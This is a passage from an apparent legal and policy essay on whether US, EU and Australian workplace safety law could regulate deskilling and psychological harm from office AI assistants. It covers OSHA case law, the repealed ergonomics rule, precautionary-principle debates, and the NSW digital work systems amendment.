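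The Court refused because Section 6(b)(5) of the Act requires protection "to the extent feasible", and the justices read "feasible" as "capable of being done". According to OSHA's later summary of the case law, a measure is technologically feasible if the means exist or industry can reasonably be expected to develop them. It is economically feasible if the industry can absorb the cost or pass it on without threatening its long-term profitability or competitive structure. OSHA must choose the cheaper of two equally protective measures, but it does not have to assign a monetary value to workers' health.

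OSHA must therefore meet a strict test before it may regulate under this section, but it has wide latitude once it does. Employers have good reason to contest the initial finding, because if they lose, they also lose most of their argument about cost. That finding was easy to make for the hazards Congress had in mind. Stevens noted that byssinosis affected as many as 30% of workers in certain rooms of some cotton mills, and that 20,000 of 50,000 insulation workers were likely to die of diseases caused by asbestos.

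### Could the Act reach a lost skill?

Section 6(b)(5) requires OSHA to ensure, as far as feasible, that no employee suffers "material impairment of health or functional capacity", even after a working life of exposure. Taken alone, the phrase seems like it could cover deskilling. Because Congress wrote "health or functional capacity", the second term presumably covers something the first does not. A claims handler who can no longer write reasoned refusals has arguably lost a capacity, and the reference to a whole working life fits a gradual loss well.

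The rest of the provision supports the opposite conclusion. It covers "toxic materials or harmful physical agents", and a chatbot is neither. Congress chose this limit deliberately. The original bill would have protected employees against "any" impairment from any hazard, which led Senator Dominick to ask what employers should do about mosquitoes in Florida. His amendment confined the provision to toxic materials and physical agents, and changed "any" impairment to "material". The original bill also listed "diminished life expectancy" beside health and functional capacity, which suggests that the drafters were thinking of functions such as breathing or gripping rather than writing letters. The loss of a skill that comes back after a few weeks of practice would also be hard to count as material.

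OSHA has read "physical agents" broadly before. In 1992, it decided to begin work under section 6(b)(5) on a rule about lifting, repetition and awkward postures, though these hazards act on the body, unlike a language model.

That leaves a standard based on section 3(8) alone, which is not limited to particular kinds of hazard. Such a standard could cover deskilling that endangers someone. For example, an operator who has let software run a chemical plant for ten years may be unable to shut it down by hand. OSHA would then be treating the lost skill as a hazard in order to prevent an explosion. The Act would still not cover the claims handler, because her employment is no less safe or healthful than before. It would cover depressive illness more easily, since that is plainly a matter of health.

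This route might bring back the argument about cost. The cotton dust ruling rested on the wording of section 6(b)(5), and the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *American Textile Mfrs. Inst., Inc. v. Donovan* (1981), notes that section 3(8) alone may imply a requirement to weigh costs and benefits. If it does, OSHA would have to weigh the time an AI assistant saves against the harm it does, which is much harder to calculate than the price of a dust filter.

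### The ergonomics rule

OSHA once tried to regulate musculoskeletal disorders, a widespread harm with many causes. These disorders affect muscles, nerves and tendons, and include back injuries and carpal tunnel syndrome. Unions asked for an emergency standard in 1991. The agency decided it lacked a sufficient basis for one, but it started ordinary rulemaking in 1992 and issued a final rule in November 2000.

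The size of the risk was never much in doubt. In 1997, private employers reported more than 626,000 of these disorders serious enough to keep someone off work. OSHA estimated that between 24 and 813 workers in every 1,000, depending on the industry, would suffer at least one during a 45-year working life. Even the lowest estimate is 24 times the benzene benchmark of 1 in 1,000, though the comparison is loose because that benchmark is for deaths.

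Cause was more difficult because force, posture, repetition and vibration combine differently in different jobs, which OSHA acknowledged made a rule harder to write. OSHA's *Ergonomics Program* (2000) therefore set no general limit on lifting or typing. The process began only when an employee reported a disorder. The employer first checked whether the disorder was serious enough, for instance because it required medical treatment or the symptoms had lasted seven days, and then whether the job involved enough of the known risk factors to reach an "action trigger". Only if both were true did the employer have to set up a programme for that job, with training, hazard analysis and control measures.

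The rule, on which OSHA had heard 714 witnesses, covered about 102 million employees and 6.1 million employers. According to GAO's *Department of Labor, Occupational Safety and Health Administration* (2000), a review by Congress's audit office, OSHA expected the rule to cost employers $4.5 billion a year, bring benefits of $9.1 billion a year and prevent 4.6 million disorders in its first decade. Half of those disorders were cases that OSHA believed went unreported, so part of the estimated benefit rested on an assumption.

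The rule took effect on 16 January 2001, four days before George W. Bush became president, and lasted about two months. The Senate voted 56 to 44 to overturn it, and the House voted 223 to 206, according to Relias Media's *In a flash, Congress kills ergo legislation, ending decade of OSHA action*. ISHN's *It's all over for OSHA's ergo rule* describes this as the first use of the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets Congress cancel recent regulations, and the first time Congress had rejected an OSHA standard. The repeal, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 107–5* (2001), is one sentence long and gives no reasons.

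The administration's budget office objected that the rule covered an extremely broad class of injuries "whose cause is subject to considerable debate". Bush (2001) complained of "uncertain benefits", billions of dollars in costs and a one-size-fits-all approach. The last complaint is a little unfair because the rule applied job by job, although every employer would have had to learn the procedure.

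No court ruled on whether OSHA's evidence was good enough, so the episode does not show how the legal test treats a harm with many causes. It does show why regulating a harm that occurs in every industry is politically difficult, since every industry has a reason to oppose the rule. A coalition of 51 trade groups warned that no job in America would be unaffected. OSHA estimated the cost at about $700 a year per workplace, which came to billions across the economy. A rule on office AI would have the same reach and much weaker evidence behind it. OSHA also cannot just try again with ergonomics, because the Congressional Review Act bars an agency from reissuing a cancelled rule in substantially the same form unless Congress passes a new law allowing it.

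### The general duty clause today

Without a standard, OSHA went back to the general duty clause. It had issued more than 550 ergonomics citations under the clause by 1999, and most of the cited employers had chosen to fix the problem rather than contest the citation. In its guidance for employers, OSHA still warns that it will cite ergonomic hazards or send "hazard alert letters" where appropriate. Inspectors send these letters when they identify a hazard but cannot document serious physical harm. A letter is probably the most that a federal inspector could do at present about a complaint involving an AI assistant, and it does not compel the employer to do anything.

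The agency has also proposed to narrow the clause. OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Standards; Interpretation of the General Duty Clause* (2025) would not require employers to remove a hazard that arises from an "inherently risky" activity if the activity is integral to a professional or performance-based occupation, the hazard cannot be removed without fundamentally altering or prohibiting the activity, and the employer has already made reasonable efforts to control the hazard. The examples include live entertainment, professional sport, work with animals and dangerous journalism. OSHA took comments until 1 November 2025 and does not appear to have issued a final version.

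The idea, which OSHA now provisionally accepts, comes from a 2014 dissent by Brett Kavanaugh, then a federal appeals court judge. The court upheld a citation that required the marine park SeaWorld to keep its trainers away from killer whales during shows. Kavanaugh objected that Congress had never meant OSHA to remake familiar entertainments, and gave punt returns in American football as another example.

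The proposal would have little direct effect on office work. OSHA expects it to affect about 1,500 employees, and summarising insurance policies is not inherently risky in the way a stunt is. OSHA's reasoning could matter more, because it relies on the "major questions doctrine", under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in 2022 to block OSHA's requirement that large employers have their staff vaccinated against Covid-19 or tested. The majority also considered Covid-19 a risk of daily life, one that most people face at work just as they do elsewhere. An employer could make the same argument about a chatbot that its staff also use at home.

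Twenty-two states and territories run their own workplace safety programmes for both private and public employers. These programmes must be at least as effective as the federal one and may be stricter, so a state could require employers to assess AI-related stress even if OSHA never does.

### A small effect on a common illness

Suppose that 5.0% of office workers develop a depressive illness in a given year, and that using AI at work raises this to 5.1%. (Both figures are invented.) That is one extra case per 1,000 workers a year, or about 102,000 extra cases a year if it held for all 102 million employees whom the ergonomics rule covered. Over a 45-year career it would mean 45 extra cases per 1,000 workers, though some people would fall ill more than once. OSHA's benchmark is one death per 1,000 over the same period. Nobody has established how many cases of depressive illness are equivalent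 to one death, but OSHA could fairly argue that 45 cases are significant.

It would first have to show that they exist. The number of people a study needs in each group, one using AI and one not, is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who fall ill in the two groups. The figure 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The term in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance. With shares of 0.050 and 0.051, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0959 ÷ 0.000001, or about 752,000 people per group. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the shares, halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of people required.

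| Yearly illness without AI and with it | Extra cases per 1,000 workers | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0% and 10.0% | 50 | about 430 |
| 5.0% and 6.0% | 10 | about 8,100 |
| 5.0% and 5.5% | 5 | about 31,000 |
| 5.0% and 5.1% | 1 | about 752,000 |

Benzene's harm was far easier to detect than the harm in the AI example, even though it affected a smaller share of workers each year. One study that OSHA cited had found seven excess leukaemia deaths among about 600 people over 25 years, or roughly half an extra death per 1,000 workers a year. Those seven deaths stand out because leukaemia is so rare. In the AI study, about 37,600 people would fall ill in one group and 38,350 in the other. A slight difference in age or job security between the groups could produce that gap even if AI had no effect. Assigning people at random would solve this problem, but researchers would have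 to persuade 1.5 million workers to take part and half of them to do without AI for a year.

A more realistic study, with 10,000 people in each group, would miss the effect about 94% of the time. An employer would be wrong to cite its null result as proof that AI is harmless, and a union would be wrong to treat it as a near miss, because a study of that size could not distinguish a rise to 5.1% from a fall to 4.9%. This uncertainty is a good reason to keep some threshold. Stevens worried about the thousands of workplace substances already suspected of causing cancer, and a regulator that acted on every undetectable effect would impose many rules that did nothing.

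The law does not formally require proof of this kind. If it did, 100,000 people a year could fall ill indefinitely without triggering a standard. "More likely than not" is a lower bar than the 5% convention, and the Act requires OSHA to use the best available evidence. The agency could study the heaviest users, among whom any effect is probably larger, and use the results to estimate the risk to everyone else. A study of a few hundred or a few thousand people might then be enough. But OSHA would need a defensible estimate of how the risk falls as use falls, and it had maintained that it could not construct one for benzene.

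Stevens suggested improving such estimates over time by requiring monitoring and medical tests even for workers exposed below the limit. For AI, that might mean recording how much people use the tool and comparing it with sickness absence. However, OSHA's power to require such monitoring comes as part of a standard, and OSHA must find a significant risk before it sets one. German law avoids this circle by making the risk assessment a separate duty. In the United States, someone would have to pay for the research beforehand, as the government did when its scientists counted leukaemia cases at two Ohio factories.

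## How much evidence does a precautionary standard require?

A precautionary standard lets an authority act earlier than OSHA can, while scientists still disagree about whether the harm is real. Even then, the authority needs some evidence. European Union courts expect a thorough scientific assessment that yields more than conjecture. Beyond that minimum, how much evidence is enough depends largely on how burdensome the measure is and how bad the harm would be.

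### Weak and strong precaution

Prevention means acting against a risk that people already understand, while precaution means acting when it is still uncertain whether something causes harm, or how much. An employer who gives press operators ear protection is practicing prevention, because noise is known to cause hearing loss. A hazard can move from one category to the other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos, whose dangers regulators disregarded because they lacked proof that it caused lung disease. By the time they had the proof, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

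The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle comes from a declaration on the environment that governments agreed on at a 1992 United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro. They declared that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out one excuse for inaction, but it doesn't oblige anyone to act.

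About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drafted the stronger version in 1998 at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin. They wanted authorities to take precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. They also put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

In the insurance office, the weak version would stop the employer from dismissing a complaint about the AI assistant merely because nobody has proved that it does harm. Under the strong version, the employer or the software company would have to show that the assistant was safe before the claims handlers started using it. (That need not mean absolute proof of safety. Most defenders of the strong version want evidence up to some set threshold, which leaves the awkward job of setting it.)

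### What EU law asks for

The EU treaty names the precautionary principle without defining it, so the main official account is the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). It is guidance and does not change the law. The Commission applies the principle to human, animal and plant health as well as the environment, and describes roughly this procedure:

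1. Someone identifies a possible harmful effect of a product or activity.
2. Scientists evaluate the risk as completely as they can. They try to establish what the hazard is, how the effect varies with the dose, how many people are exposed, and how likely and severe the harm would be. They also report what they are unsure of.
3. If the risk is still too uncertain to determine, politicians decide whether it is acceptable.

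The Commission says that a lack of proof of cause and effect, or of a relationship between dose and response, should not justify inaction. It also says decision-makers should consider a minority scientific view if the scientists who hold it are credible. It adds that precaution is often needed for harms that appear long after exposure, because their causes are harder to prove.

Politicians may decide to do nothing, or only to fund research or warn the public. If they go further, the measure must be proportionate to their chosen level of protection and consistent with how they treat similar risks. They must compare the likely consequences of acting with those of not acting, and review the measure as new evidence arrives, although it can stay in force as long as the science remains inconclusive.

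The EU's Court of First Instance, now the General Court, tested these ideas in a case about animal feed. Farmers were giving livestock small doses of the antibiotic virginiamycin to speed their growth. Doctors use related antibiotics against human infections, and Danish scientists feared that bacteria would become resistant in animals and pass the resistance to people. Denmark banned the additive. Segnana (2002) recounts in *The Precautionary Principle* that the EU's scientific committee found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, where hospitals were not yet using these antibiotics. The committee also said that nobody could complete a risk assessment without figures on how much resistance passed from livestock. Denmark then submitted an experiment on live rats as new evidence that resistance could transfer, but the committee replied that it added nothing new.

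The Council, which represents the member states' governments, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics anyway, in December 1998. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, sued (case T-13/99) and lost on 11 September 2002. The Court of First Instance held that a risk assessment need not provide "conclusive scientific evidence" that the risk is real, but that a measure can't rest on a "purely hypothetical" risk or on scientifically unverified conjecture. In the companion case, *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), the court held that, at a minimum, the available data must adequately back up the risk and the authority must have carried out "as thorough a scientific risk assessment as possible" in the circumstances.

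The judges left the authority free to decide how much risk society should accept. They would overturn its decision only for a manifest error, a misuse of power or a clear excess of its discretion. The authority could even reject its own committee's advice, as long as it gave reasons of a comparable scientific standard. The judges reasoned that scientists have expertise but no democratic mandate. They also took into account that antibiotic resistance is virtually irreversible and that doctors might need the drugs later, even if few prescribed them at the time.

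Under this ruling, a regulator whose only argument was that nobody has shown chatbots to be harmless would lose, because that is true of every product. But one with a plausible mechanism and several studies pointing the same way might well win, even if an expert committee considered those studies inadequate. The court examined closely whether the Council had assessed the scientific evidence properly, but it reviewed the Council's conclusion rather lightly. Germany's Federal Labour Court has a similar interest in procedure, but a works council has far less discretion than the Council.

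Pfizer's case also concerned whether the Council could ban the additive, not whether it had to, so the court's reasoning would not help a trade union force a reluctant government to restrict office AI. Employers' duties under EU law come from a separate Framework Directive. Because the Commission describes the precautionary principle in terms of health, the principle, like the American statute, is hard to apply to a claims handler who has merely forgotten how to write a refusal letter.

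Who bears the burden of proof depends on the product. Medicines, pesticides and food additives need approval before anyone can sell them, so the producer must supply the evidence. For most other products, users or public authorities must show the danger. The European Commission allows a precautionary measure to shift that burden to the producer, but only case by case.

### A threshold that depends on cost

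A simple calculation shows why "enough evidence" can't be one fixed amount. Suppose a measure costs C and would prevent a loss L, but there is only a probability p that the harm is real. Without the measure, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the cost is C whether or not the harm exists. Acting is therefore worthwhile when

p × L > C, which is the same as p > C/L.

A precaution that would prevent the whole loss is worth taking once the probability of harm exceeds C/L, the cost of the precaution divided by the loss. In an invented example, a harmful assistant would cause a loss worth 2,000 per worker. A short training session on checking the assistant's output costs 20 per worker, so its threshold is 20/2,000, or 1%. Having a colleague re-read every letter costs 1,000, so its threshold is 50%. This matches the "more likely than not" test from the benzene case, which is sensible for a measure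 that costs half as much as the harm but far too strict for the training session.

Few measures prevent all of a loss. If a measure prevents only a share s of it, the threshold becomes C/(s × L).

| Cost per worker | Loss if the harm is real | Share of loss prevented | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,000 | all | 1% |
| 20 | 2,000 | a quarter | 4% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | all | 50% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | a quarter | 200%, so never worthwhile |

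In the last row, better evidence of harm would not justify the measure, which costs twice what it could save. A works council and an employer can argue for months about the science when the problem is that the proposed measure doesn't work well enough.

The calculation also works with rough estimates. If experts can say only that the probability is between 5% and 30%, the training session passes and the second reader fails, whatever the true value in that range. A precise figure matters only when the threshold falls inside the range.

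The threshold depends on the average loss, so it is the same whether every handler suffers an equal small loss or one in a hundred loses the equivalent of 200,000 and the rest lose nothing. Most people would try harder to prevent the second. The calculation also ignores that the employer pays for the second reader and receives most of the time the assistant saves, while the handlers bear the harm. EU law corrects for this slightly by giving public health more weight than economic considerations. If a regulator counted each unit of lost health double, the threshold for the second reader would fall from 50% to 25%.

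Timing is a bigger omission. In the second-reader example, suppose there is a 60% chance that the harm is real. The expected loss is 0.6 × 2,000 = 1,200, so the employer should apparently pay the 1,000 now. But suppose also that a one-year study costing 50 per worker would settle the question, and that only 200 of the 2,000 would arrive in the first year. The employer could run the study and pay for the second reader only if it found harm, at an expected cost of 50 + 0.6 × (200 + 1,000) = 770, which is less than 1,000.

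The employer should instead act at once if the whole loss becomes permanent within the first year, because the study would come too late to prevent any of it. The expected cost of waiting for the study would then be 50 + 0.6 × 2,000 = 1,250. Drug-resistant bacteria look more like this permanent case than the slow one, but a drafting skill that returns after a few weeks' practice looks more like the slow case.

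The saving from waiting depends on somebody doing the study. An employer who waits without collecting evidence is doing nothing, at an expected cost of 1,200. For the same reason, a measure is worth more if it produces evidence while it protects people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a framework by Randall in which an authority should need less evidence to adopt a remedy that is likely to reveal more about the threat.

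### Can precaution forbid everything?

The most influential objection to strong precaution is Sunstein's (2003) argument in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that it "leads in no direction at all", because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk. If an unproven risk is enough to forbid an activity, then regulating that activity is also forbidden, because regulation carries unproven risks too.

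A strong precautionary rule would require removing an office AI assistant because it might make a lonely handler dependent on it. But without the assistant, the office might return to the workload that was wearing everyone out, and the handler might be lonelier. Nobody has ruled out those harms either, so the rule, applied consistently, forbids both keeping the assistant and removing it.

Sunstein argues that people miss this because they look at only some of the risks. They dislike a loss more than they value an equal gain, so they give more weight to the skills a new tool might erode than to the overtime it might save. They also worry most about dangers that come easily to mind, and a disturbing news story about someone attached to a chatbot is more memorable than a slightly easier working week. When an outcome frightens them, they tend to neglect how unlikely it is.

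He does accept that regulators should not demand certainty and that even a low risk may justify a rule. In *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (2005), he recommends balancing costs against benefits instead. That is close to the C/L calculation, provided that C includes any harm the measure causes.

Weak precaution avoids the paralysis, but Sunstein considers it trivial, since hardly anyone defends waiting for absolute proof. Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* describes the resulting dilemma, in which critics call the principle either vacuous or irrational, depending on how one reads it. The history of asbestos is a fair answer to the charge that it is vacuous. People did use the lack of proof as a reason not to regulate, so a rule against doing so would have made a difference.

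The philosopher Stephen Gardiner answers the second charge by limiting when strong precaution applies. He starts from a decision rule called maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Used everywhere, this is too timid. If one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5, maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore accepts the rule only under four conditions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises:

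- Nobody can reliably estimate how likely the outcomes are.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that the rule rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The feared outcomes are realistic.

These conditions fit a possible climate catastrophe better than most everyday AI use. For everyday use, the first condition may hold, and perhaps the fourth. The second does not, because employers and many workers care about the time AI saves. The third usually fails too, since a benefit could outweigh some loss of drafting skill, though severe emotional dependence in a vulnerable person comes closer to meeting it. Gardiner's reply therefore saves the principle from paralysis over diffuse harms mostly by excluding them from its scope.

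Steel's reply is more useful here because it adjusts the principle to the case. He begins with the weak version as a rule about how to decide, under which uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction in the face of a serious threat. An authority then has to specify what harm it wants to avoid, how much evidence will trigger action, and what the action will be. These three must be in proportion, which for Steel involves two tests. Consistency requires that the version of the principle used to recommend a precaution not also recommend against it. Efficiency requires the authority to choose the least costly precaution that passes the consistency test.

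A union might propose forbidding any change in AI use that even one study links to depression. If one study linked heavy chatbot use to depression and another linked losing a chatbot to depression, the proposal would forbid both introducing the assistant and withdrawing it. The proposal would therefore lead to the paralysis Sunstein describes and fail Steel's first test. The union could instead require stronger evidence for a ban, or keep the low threshold and ask for a milder measure, such as an hour a week of unaided drafting. That measure would be unlikely to make anyone ill, so the same threshold would probably not rule it out.

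Steel would be less satisfied with the C/L calculation. He argues that authorities should not use a method that stalls when nobody can supply a probability, as conventional cost-benefit analysis can. A rough range avoids much of this problem, as the training session showed, but someone still has to justify the range.

These replies leave Sunstein's objection strong against banning office AI on thin evidence but weak against modest changes in how people use it. The objection also has less force against EU law than against the Wingspread version, because the Commission already requires authorities to examine the consequences of both action and inaction. Still, Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong version partly because it requires firms to research the risks of what they sell. Firms have little reason to do that research if they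 may sell a product until someone else proves it dangerous.

### Wait for evidence, or make rules that produce it?

The same dispute now appears in AI policy as a debate over "evidence-based policy". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, invoked empirical evidence and science when he vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in 2024. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made the academic case in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in 2025. In a 2024 version, Bommasani and other co-authors wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the risks it addresses should meet a high evidentiary standard. They also called for research on marginal risk, the risk AI adds to what people already face without it.

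That is reasonable but incomplete. A highly committal policy has a large C, which calls for a high probability. Marginal risk is also the right measure when handlers overlooked policy exclusions and felt lonely long before their office had an assistant.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that demands for evidence before regulation can delay the rules needed to obtain that evidence. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while a nutrition label requirement is process regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these usually cost less and generate information.

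The two camps are therefore closer than their titles suggest. Neither defends expensive restrictions on weak evidence. They differ more over whether the existing evidence fairly represents the danger, and Casper and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that it does. Companies choose what to disclose, and industry funds much of the research. Researchers study what is easy to measure and so neglect subtle social effects. Lawyers advise companies not to write down the dangers they notice, because an opponent may later read the documents in court. American employers have a similar reason not to survey their staff about a hazard.

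Diffuse harms are especially hard to measure. A laboratory can test in an afternoon whether a chatbot gives a wrong answer. It takes at least three years and a comparison group to find out whether three years of using the chatbot has left people less able to work without it. If policymakers apply the same evidentiary standard to both harms, they will regulate wrong answers and ignore lost skills, even if losing skills does more damage.

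Casper and colleagues also compare today's calls for evidence with those of earlier industries. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence" on tobacco. They add that the 2024 article did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to for-profit companies. These are good reasons to check who is asking for more research, but they are weak evidence about whether AI is harmful. Someone defending a harmless product would have asked for evidence in much the same words. Nobody collects those cases, while people remember tobacco and asbestos because those dangers turned out to be real.

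They propose 15 requirements for governments to adopt, including independent risk assessments, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, and regular reports from developers on how people use their systems and with what effects. The EU was the only one of the seven jurisdictions they compared that required these regular reports on use and effects in February 2025. They expect some critics to call the list burdensome, and reply that leading developers have already promised to do some of the most demanding items. They expect others to call it the first step towards heavier regulation, and reply that if a legislature later goes further because of the information, evidence-based policy has worked as intended.

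The answer about burden is weaker when the duty falls on ordinary employers. A few large AI developers can absorb some extra paperwork, but a modest cost per workplace adds up to a large total when every employer has to pay it, as with OSHA's ergonomics rule. A process rule therefore has to pass the C/L test like any other rule, with some credit for the evidence it yields. The 15 requirements also fall mainly on companies that build AI. A developer can report how many messages its users send, but it doesn't know which users have stopped eating lunch with colleagues or can no longer draft a letter without help. Only people in the office can find that out, and a duty to check for such changes would have to come from workplace law.

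## How do Australia and the European Union regulate psychosocial hazards before anyone is injured?

Employers in Australia must look for psychosocial hazards and control them even if nobody has fallen ill. Employers in the European Union have much the same duty, although the directive that creates it does not name psychosocial hazards. Neither system requires a regulator to find a significant risk first, whereas OSHA must do so before it issues a standard. In February 2026, the Australian state of New South Wales passed a law on AI and other digital systems at work. Most of it had not taken effect by mid-2026, and its most specific duties concern systems that assign work. An AI assistant that employees use by choice falls mainly under the older, broader duties, which protect health but not skills.

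### Putting the hazard into the law

Australia's states and territories run their own workplace safety systems, but most have adopted a model law maintained by Safe Work Australia, a national policy agency. The law defines health to include psychological health, so it had always applied to psychosocial risks, as Safe Work Australia (2022) pointed out. Still, an employer could read a general duty to keep people safe and think only of physical hazards. In 2022, the agency published model regulations that define psychosocial hazards and expressly require employers to manage them.

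Australia's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Managing Psychosocial Risk and Other Measures) Regulations* (2023) brought rules on psychosocial hazards into federal law on 1 April 2023. They define a psychosocial hazard as one that arises from the design or management of work, the work environment, equipment, or the way people behave towards each other, and that "may cause psychological harm", whether or not it may also cause physical harm. The American general duty clause covers only physical harm.

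In the insurance office, the employer would start with the quota that gives handlers two minutes to check each letter the assistant drafts. The quota is part of the design of work, and constant time pressure may cause psychological harm, so the quota is a hazard even if every handler feels fine today. The employer must then remove the risk or, if that is not reasonably practicable, reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. When choosing how to do this, it must consider how long, how often and how severely handlers are exposed, and how hazards combine. For example, handlers may cope with a tight quota until the firm also cuts the number of experienced colleagues they can ask for help.

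The strength of the evidence still matters, but at a later stage than in Hamburg or Washington. Under the model Act, what is "reasonably practicable" depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and what the employer knows or ought to know about the hazard and ways of controlling it. Cost is considered last, including whether it is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

That phrase lowers the threshold from the previous section, where a second reader who cost 1,000 and prevented a loss of 2,000 was worthwhile only if the harm was at least 50% likely. Suppose a court considered a cost grossly disproportionate only if it was more than three times the expected loss. (The factor of three is invented, since the Act doesn't give one.) The employer would then have to pay for the second reader if the harm was at least about 17% likely, since 3 × 17% × 2,000 is about 1,000. The training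 session, at 20 per handler, would become compulsory at about 0.3%. An employer that thought the harm only 10% likely could still refuse the second reader, but not the training.

SafeWork NSW, the safety regulator in New South Wales, can also intervene before anyone is injured. True (2026), in *NSW WHS Laws*, relays a report that the agency ordered the University of Technology Sydney to pause a restructuring, citing a "serious and imminent risk of psychological harm" from inadequate consultation. The regulator can probably act faster than a Hamburg works council, but an imminent risk is a fairly high bar, and a restructuring that threatens jobs is a much more definite event than the slow loss of a drafting skill.

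Other jurisdictions use the same technique. Sweden requires employers to ensure that the tasks they assign do not create unhealthy workloads, which means matching staff and time to the demands of the work. Belgium's well-being law defines psychosocial risks by their sources, such as the organisation and content of work, and counts only those that the employer can influence and that objectively involve a danger, so an employee's unhappiness with the assistant would not be enough there. British Columbia made its own proposal in 2026.

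### Victoria's version

Victoria never adopted the common text. Its government promised rules on psychological health in May 2021, and the *Occupational Health and Safety (Psychological Health) Regulations 2025* took effect on 1 December 2025. According to WorkSafe Victoria's *Psychological health regulations frequently asked questions*, a psychosocial hazard is a factor in work or in personal interactions that may cause an employee "negative psychological responses that create a risk to the employee's health or safety".

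This definition links the work to the response and the response to the risk. Ible and Greeves (2025), in *Victoria's new psychosocial health regulations start December 2025*, note that the responses may be cognitive, emotional or behavioural. This breadth seems to help complaints about AI fit the definition, since misplaced confidence in a machine is arguably a cognitive response and avoiding colleagues is a behavioural one.

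The second link also excludes many of these complaints. Victoria's rules would cover a mechanic who could lose a hand because he trusts an assistant's wrong answer about whether a machine is switched off. They would not cover a claims handler who trusts an assistant that missed an exclusion and approves the claim, because his mistake endangers the insurer's money, not his own health.

The regulations also give examples of hazards, and the list quoted by the law firm Lander & Rogers includes bullying, low job control, low role clarity, and both high and low job demands. An AI assistant can raise demands by leaving a handler with twice as many letters to check, or lower them by reducing the job to clicking "approve". Deskilling would most likely appear in a Victorian risk assessment under low job demands, because Karimova's ILO working paper places deskilling next to the under-use of skills.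 Even then, the employer would look for boredom, stress or illness caused by the undemanding job. The handler's ability to write a refusal letter would matter only as a sign of how undemanding the job had become.

Victoria is stricter than the other states about how employers control these risks. If an employer can't remove a risk, it must change the work itself, for example its design, management or equipment. It may rely on training alone only where no other measure is reasonably practicable, and if it combines training with other measures, training must not be the main one. Many firms worried about overreliance would start with a short course on checking AI output, which looked like good value in the cost calculation. In Victoria, that course alone would rarely be enough for a risk the regulations cover. The employer would also have to consider easing the quota so that handlers have time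 to check the output.

Employers must also review their measures at certain moments. These include:

- before any change to a process or system of work that is likely to alter the risk
- when new information about a hazard becomes available to the employer
- when an employee reports a psychological injury or a psychosocial hazard
- when a health and safety representative asks for a review

A firm planning to build an assistant into its claims process would therefore often have to review its measures before launch. A well-publicised study of AI and burnout might trigger another review, though Ible and Greeves say it is not yet clear how thorough WorkSafe will expect reviews to be. German employers also have to update their assessments, but a dispute over the method can delay this for years. A Victorian employer has to consult its employees but can begin without their agreement.

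The government dropped two duties that had been in an earlier draft. Employers with more than 50 employees would have had to report psychosocial complaints to WorkSafe every six months, and employers would have needed written prevention plans for certain hazards. Dropping the reports saved firms some paperwork but left the regulator without a regular source of evidence on harms that rarely show up in injury statistics. Shortly before the rules took effect, WorkSafe said it was not considering major changes to how it enforces the law.

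### What New South Wales added

The New South Wales government introduced its bill on digital systems on 19 November 2025. According to the official history, NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2025* (2025), both houses had passed it by 12 February 2026, and it received assent six days later. The government presented the bill as a response to a parliamentary committee that had reported in 2022 on technology and the future of work, after 53 submissions and seven public hearings. Unlike OSHA, which had to estimate how many workers would be hurt before it could regulate ergonomics, a parliament does not have to meet any such test. It can therefore act on evidence that would be too weak to support an American safety standard.

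The version of NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026) that went to the upper house defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". The original bill also listed software. According to the law firm Mallesons' commentary, *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws*, Parliament removed that word because it might have covered email and messaging. The remaining definition is still very wide, since even a spreadsheet that ranks claims by value arguably contains an algorithm.

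The Act creates two duties. Under section 19(3)(c1), a business must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its use of digital work systems does not put workers' health and safety at risk. Section 21A then deals with the allocation of work. A business must ensure that a system that allocates work does not endanger health and safety, again so far as is reasonably practicable. It must also consider whether allocating work by or with such a system leads to:

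- excessive or unreasonable workloads
- excessive or unreasonable metrics to assess and track workers' performance
- excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance
- unlawful discrimination

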